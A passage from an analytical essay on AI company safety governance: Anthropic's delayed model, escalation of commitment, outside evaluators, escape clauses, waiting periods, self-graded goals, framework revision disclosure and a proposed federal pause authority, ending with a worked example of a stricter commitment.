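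Neither claim is refuted. OpenAI's delay in September may have given Anthropic less to lose by waiting, since a company falls less far behind when a close rival has also slowed. Karnofsky predicted that no frontier developer would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. A short delay that didn't come from the policy is consistent with that prediction.

The old promise might also have influenced Anthropic after it was withdrawn. It had helped to attract employees who care about safety, and it had given critics a standard for judging the company. By November both groups were unhappy. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. A coalition organised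 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei might have chosen to wait without this pressure, but if it mattered, a withdrawn commitment can still restrain a company through the people who remember it.

Outsiders can't separate these causes, partly because they learn about such decisions mainly from the companies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious from outside. The public would probably never hear about a delay that a developer considered and rejected.

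In all of these cases, the company intended to carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI postponed training, limited access or waited for better classifiers, and neither announced that it had cancelled a model because of what the model could do. Research on escalation is mostly about whether people will abandon a failing course of action, which is harder than postponing it. A manager who postpones a project doesn't have to admit that it was a mistake and can describe the delay, perhaps truthfully, as part of doing the project well.

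January will be a slightly harder test because Anthropic has now said publicly that it will wait longer if its safety and security work falls short. This is a small precommitment, made a few weeks ahead, and Anthropic itself will judge whether the work is good enough.

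## Which designs would make it easier to stop and harder to bend the rule?

The executives who will judge Anthropic's safety work in January also run the programme that is on hold until they decide. A different design could have someone else judge the work, fix the length of the delay, or define in advance what counts as good enough safety work. Nobody has compared such designs across AI companies, so the evidence for each comes from experiments, banks and the short record of a few AI developers.

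### Who declares that a model has crossed a threshold?

The development team knows a model best and loses most from a delay, so companies usually give the final decision to someone more senior. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and what the company will do, and they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

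A separate officer can check the programme only if the officer is independent of it. Anthropic's officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. Staff can report a suspected breach to another executive instead of the officer, and a complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. A board is less involved in the work, but it gets most of its information from management and may have approved the spending itself.

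Outside evaluators most resemble the newcomers who did best in the experiment on failing products and the new bank managers who were quicker to recognise bad loans. Anthropic has begun to bring some into the company. Johnson says that the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR have "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every leading developer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the proposal to bank supervision, in which government examiners look at a bank's loans for themselves. Having outsiders check for themselves would make it harder for a developer to act like the loan officers who avoided downgrading their own borrowers.

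However, access doesn't give the evaluators authority. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision with its executives. In its formal outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they will often be criticising a decision that the executives have already made. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share the staff's outlook, and new decision makers are more likely to escalate when they feel connected to the person who made the first choice. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and people with close personal ties to its staff from its formal reviews, but embedded evaluators will find it harder to keep that distance. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 who should pay embedded evaluators, what they should see and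 how to protect their independence.

### How severe should the consequence be?

A harsh consequence for declaring a danger gives a developer more reason not to declare it. In the earlier calculation, where an incident meant a loss of 10 for the developer, raising the loss for declaring from 1 to 6 moved the cut-off for declaring from a 0.1 chance of danger to 0.6.

A graded rule is meant to avoid this by starting with a milder step, such as closer monitoring, and keeping the pause for later. It works less well if everybody can see that the first step may lead to a pause. Suppose half of all first declarations end in a pause that adds a loss of 5. The average loss from a first declaration is then 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, and the developer waits until it puts the chance of danger at 0.35. That is still better than 0.6. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier thresholds of this kind for AI research,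 with less demanding safeguards, but Anthropic hasn't yet added them.

Under a graded rule, a company may move from step to step without reaching one that makes it stop, much as NASA flew with a little more O-ring damage each time. The rule therefore still needs a final step that requires a halt if safeguards are missing. It should also specify what the company must halt. METR counts stopping deployment and stopping development as separate commitments, and a company that only holds back a release can still use the model to build the next one.

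The condition for ending a pause also affects a developer's incentives. Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow the industry: limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or blocking a model's training and release until its safeguards catch up. Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards safety work. A developer can end the second kind of pause by making its model safer, whereas a limit on computing power applies however careful the developer is. But this also tempts a developer to declare its safety work finished too soon, which is another reason to let somebody else judge it.

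### Escape clauses

An escape clause is meant to let a company drop a rule that has become pointless, for example because a careless rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Anthropic's version reverses the default, so the company isn't bound to delay unless it can establish either that no competitor will soon have such a model or that all who do are handling the risk well. The company also promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

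Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. Neither promise applies in those cases, so Anthropic can carry on. A stricter clause would make the developer delay unless it could show that a particular competitor was about to release a comparable model with weaker safeguards. The developer would then have a reason to gather evidence, and outsiders could check some of it. However, a developer might be right about a secretive rival and still have to delay because it couldn't prove it.

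A clause that depends on everyone else being careful also doesn't settle who has to become careful first. Suppose two developers near the threshold have each promised to match careful competitors. Their promises require them to stay careful if both already are, but don't require either to improve if both are careless.

Anthropic makes the excuse somewhat harder to use. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing and describe the company's efforts to encourage regulation. This is a form of process accountability, and it burdens the company much less than a pause would. It would work better if at least one approver had no connection with the company.

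### Waiting periods

Anthropic adopted a different kind of rule in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may become longer.

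A fixed wait has a major advantage over a capability threshold because it applies even if nobody has found the model dangerous. The wait is the same whatever an evaluation shows, so the developer gains nothing by interpreting the results generously. The wait also interrupts a programme that would otherwise continue automatically, but this will achieve little unless somebody has to decide at the end whether to continue. Without that decision, staff may come to treat the end of the wait as permission to proceed.

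Two weeks is long enough for only some tests. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks needed 24 to 48 hours to match or beat human testers, so the company could run that test several times in two weeks. The human testing, which took weeks to months, wouldn't fit, and neither would a laboratory trial of whether a model can help amateurs make weapons.

Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a much longer wait in the law, of 60 to 90 days. That would leave time for better tests but would slow research more. If a developer trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for a total of 56 days. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so researchers would nearly always be working with the previous generation. The developer would lose that time even if all four models were harmless.

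Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and much research both advances the frontier and improves safety. The trial is not part of the framework that Anthropic had in force on 2 December, so the company could shorten or drop the wait without following its procedure for changing that framework.

### Goals that a company grades itself on

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on publicity alone. The company sets dated goals, reports whether it met them and, as Williams and Freund note, accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The archive that Anthropic keeps of its old goals gives this record for 2026:

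| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March, but Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Begin ambitious security projects | 1 April | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment | 15 May, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Complete by 8 July |
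| Prototype for tracing outputs to a model's weights | 30 September | Achieved |
| Check training and models against the published constitution | 1 October | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Automated red-teaming that outperforms paid outsiders | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

*The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.*

Anthropic met most of these goals on time or nearly on time, and says they act as a "forcing function" for work that needs several departments. That helps prevent neglect, which is a different problem from escalation.

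The two goals that went less smoothly are more informative. On 5 May, ten days before the plan for an isolated research environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. But it kept the goal, built the prototypes, and by October planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon. Being able to move the deadline did no obvious harm here, and the public promise may have kept Anthropic working on the project, despite its doubts, long enough for it to prove useful.

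Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its deadline. It had checked a sample of its training data and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped the routine checks. That counts against the idea that a company will keep running a useless safeguard just because it promised one in public. But Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended, and it didn't set a new alignment goal to replace the old one. Six weeks later, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model, partly to gain time to improve its alignment.

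### What should a company have to do when it changes its framework?

The law already covers some revisions. As Zhu describes it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives a large developer 30 days after any material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send each update to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and Zhu reads the Code as requiring reasons too. Neither requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, and Zhu proposes that both should.

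To tell learning from escalation of commitment, outsiders need a list of what changed in a framework, with a reason beside each change. Suppose a company tests its models less often, makes outside review optional and drops a promise to pause, then explains that the science of evaluation has moved on. The explanation may be sincere, but a reader could accept it without learning that the promise to pause is gone. A list without reasons would reveal the loss, but the reader couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or was removing an obstacle to a launch.

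Publishing a marked-up copy of each new version is a good start because it shows readers what changed. Zhu found that Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries alone did not clearly identify two of them. However, a marked-up copy makes a corrected comma as prominent as a weakened promise. Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the list.

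Listing changes would take companies little effort. The main danger is that they would write fewer and vaguer commitments so they have less to list.

Disclosure also wouldn't stop a company from loosening a rule just before a launch. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, but a change can take effect on the day the company publishes it. A developer could instead apply stricter rules at once, but delay weaker ones for three months and not apply them to models already in training. Under that procedure, Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025 would have come too late for the model the company launched eight days later. A company that discovered a rule was harmful would have to follow it for those three months or ask an outside body for an exception.

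### A government agency with the power to order a pause

A company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own framework. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require developers at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they began to train a leading model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block both release and internal training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when to order a pause.

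Amodei proposes holding back particular models until their safeguards improve. This is compatible with his view that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because he objects to a general halt, which he fears would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Such a law would address competition directly, since a developer that had to stop would know that its American rivals faced the same rule. It would also take control of the threshold away from people with a programme to defend. But an agency's mistakes would affect the whole industry, and regulators can give way too, as the nuclear commission arguably did at Shoreham.

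An agency also needs defined thresholds and a way to measure models against them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's own plan for federal regulation, published earlier in 2026, gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define thresholds, measure models or organise the assessors. Without those details, an agency with the power to order a pause would face the same ambiguous evaluations as the companies do, and the companies' lawyers would be ready to dispute them.

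Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, and Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish a fuller plan for controlling the pace of development or explain why it won't. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, named AI regulation as a top priority for the party's new majority. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

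### How rigid should a rule be?

A rigid rule makes it harder to interpret the evidence hopefully, and the experiments suggest that limits do little when people can change them. But a rigid rule also makes its authors' mistakes harder to fix. Anthropic's three-month testing deadline led to hurried tests, and its promise to pause pressured staff to conclude that models weren't dangerous.

Flexible rules let a developer use what it has learned since writing them. Anthropic says nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need, and it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic partly concedes this in its policy, where it acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk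 assessment looks like and concludes that third parties should probably judge the arguments.

Much of the disagreement eases if the two kinds of rule apply to different things. Tests and safeguards go out of date quickly, so evaluators should be able to replace them. The rules for who decides, by when, and what happens if they can't agree don't depend on the latest research, and a company has few honest reasons to change them while a model is waiting for approval. Anthropic has mostly done the opposite with its commitment to pause. It loosened that consequence along with the technical requirements and left the decision to its executives.

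### One commitment, written twice

A cautious company might make a commitment like this invented one: "If a model develops dangerous biological capabilities, we will take appropriate steps before making it widely available." The company could do almost anything and still keep this promise, because the wording doesn't specify what counts as dangerous, who decides, or how long they have.

A stricter version might read:

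| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model solves at least half of the laboratory problems in the evaluators' private test, or they can't rule out that it would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. |
| Decider | Two independent outside evaluators decide. If either finds that the model meets the trigger, it does. |
| Deadline | They decide within 21 days of receiving the model. If they need longer, we treat it as meeting the trigger until they finish. |
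| Consequence | We use the model only for safety and security work until both evaluators confirm that its safeguards withstand their attacks. If they haven't done so after 90 days, we also stop training more capable models. |
| Revision | We may tighten this rule at once. We publish any weaker version with a list of changes and a reason for each. It takes effect after 90 days and doesn't apply to models already in training. |

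If the evaluators received a model on 1 March, they would have until 22 March to decide whether it met the trigger. If they found on 22 March that it did, the company would have until 20 June to produce working safeguards, or stop training anything more capable. Its managers could publish a weaker rule on 22 March, but it wouldn't help them with this model.

Letting either evaluator trigger the rule means accepting more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous models. Suppose each evaluator wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless models and misses 20 percent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. The rule would then catch 96 percent of dangerous models but hold up 36 percent of harmless ones. If both evaluators had to agree, it would hold up only 4 percent of harmless models but miss 36 percent of dangerous ones. Real evaluators would probably share some blind spots, so adding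 a second one would help less than these figures suggest.

A determined company could still get around the new wording by calling a model unfinished and keeping it from the evaluators while its own staff used it every day. To prevent this, the deadline might have to run from the first internal use. The rule also has no escape clause, and a developer with a careless rival close behind would soon ask for one. Unless a law or contract made the rule binding, the board could also withdraw the whole framework, including its 90-day waiting period.
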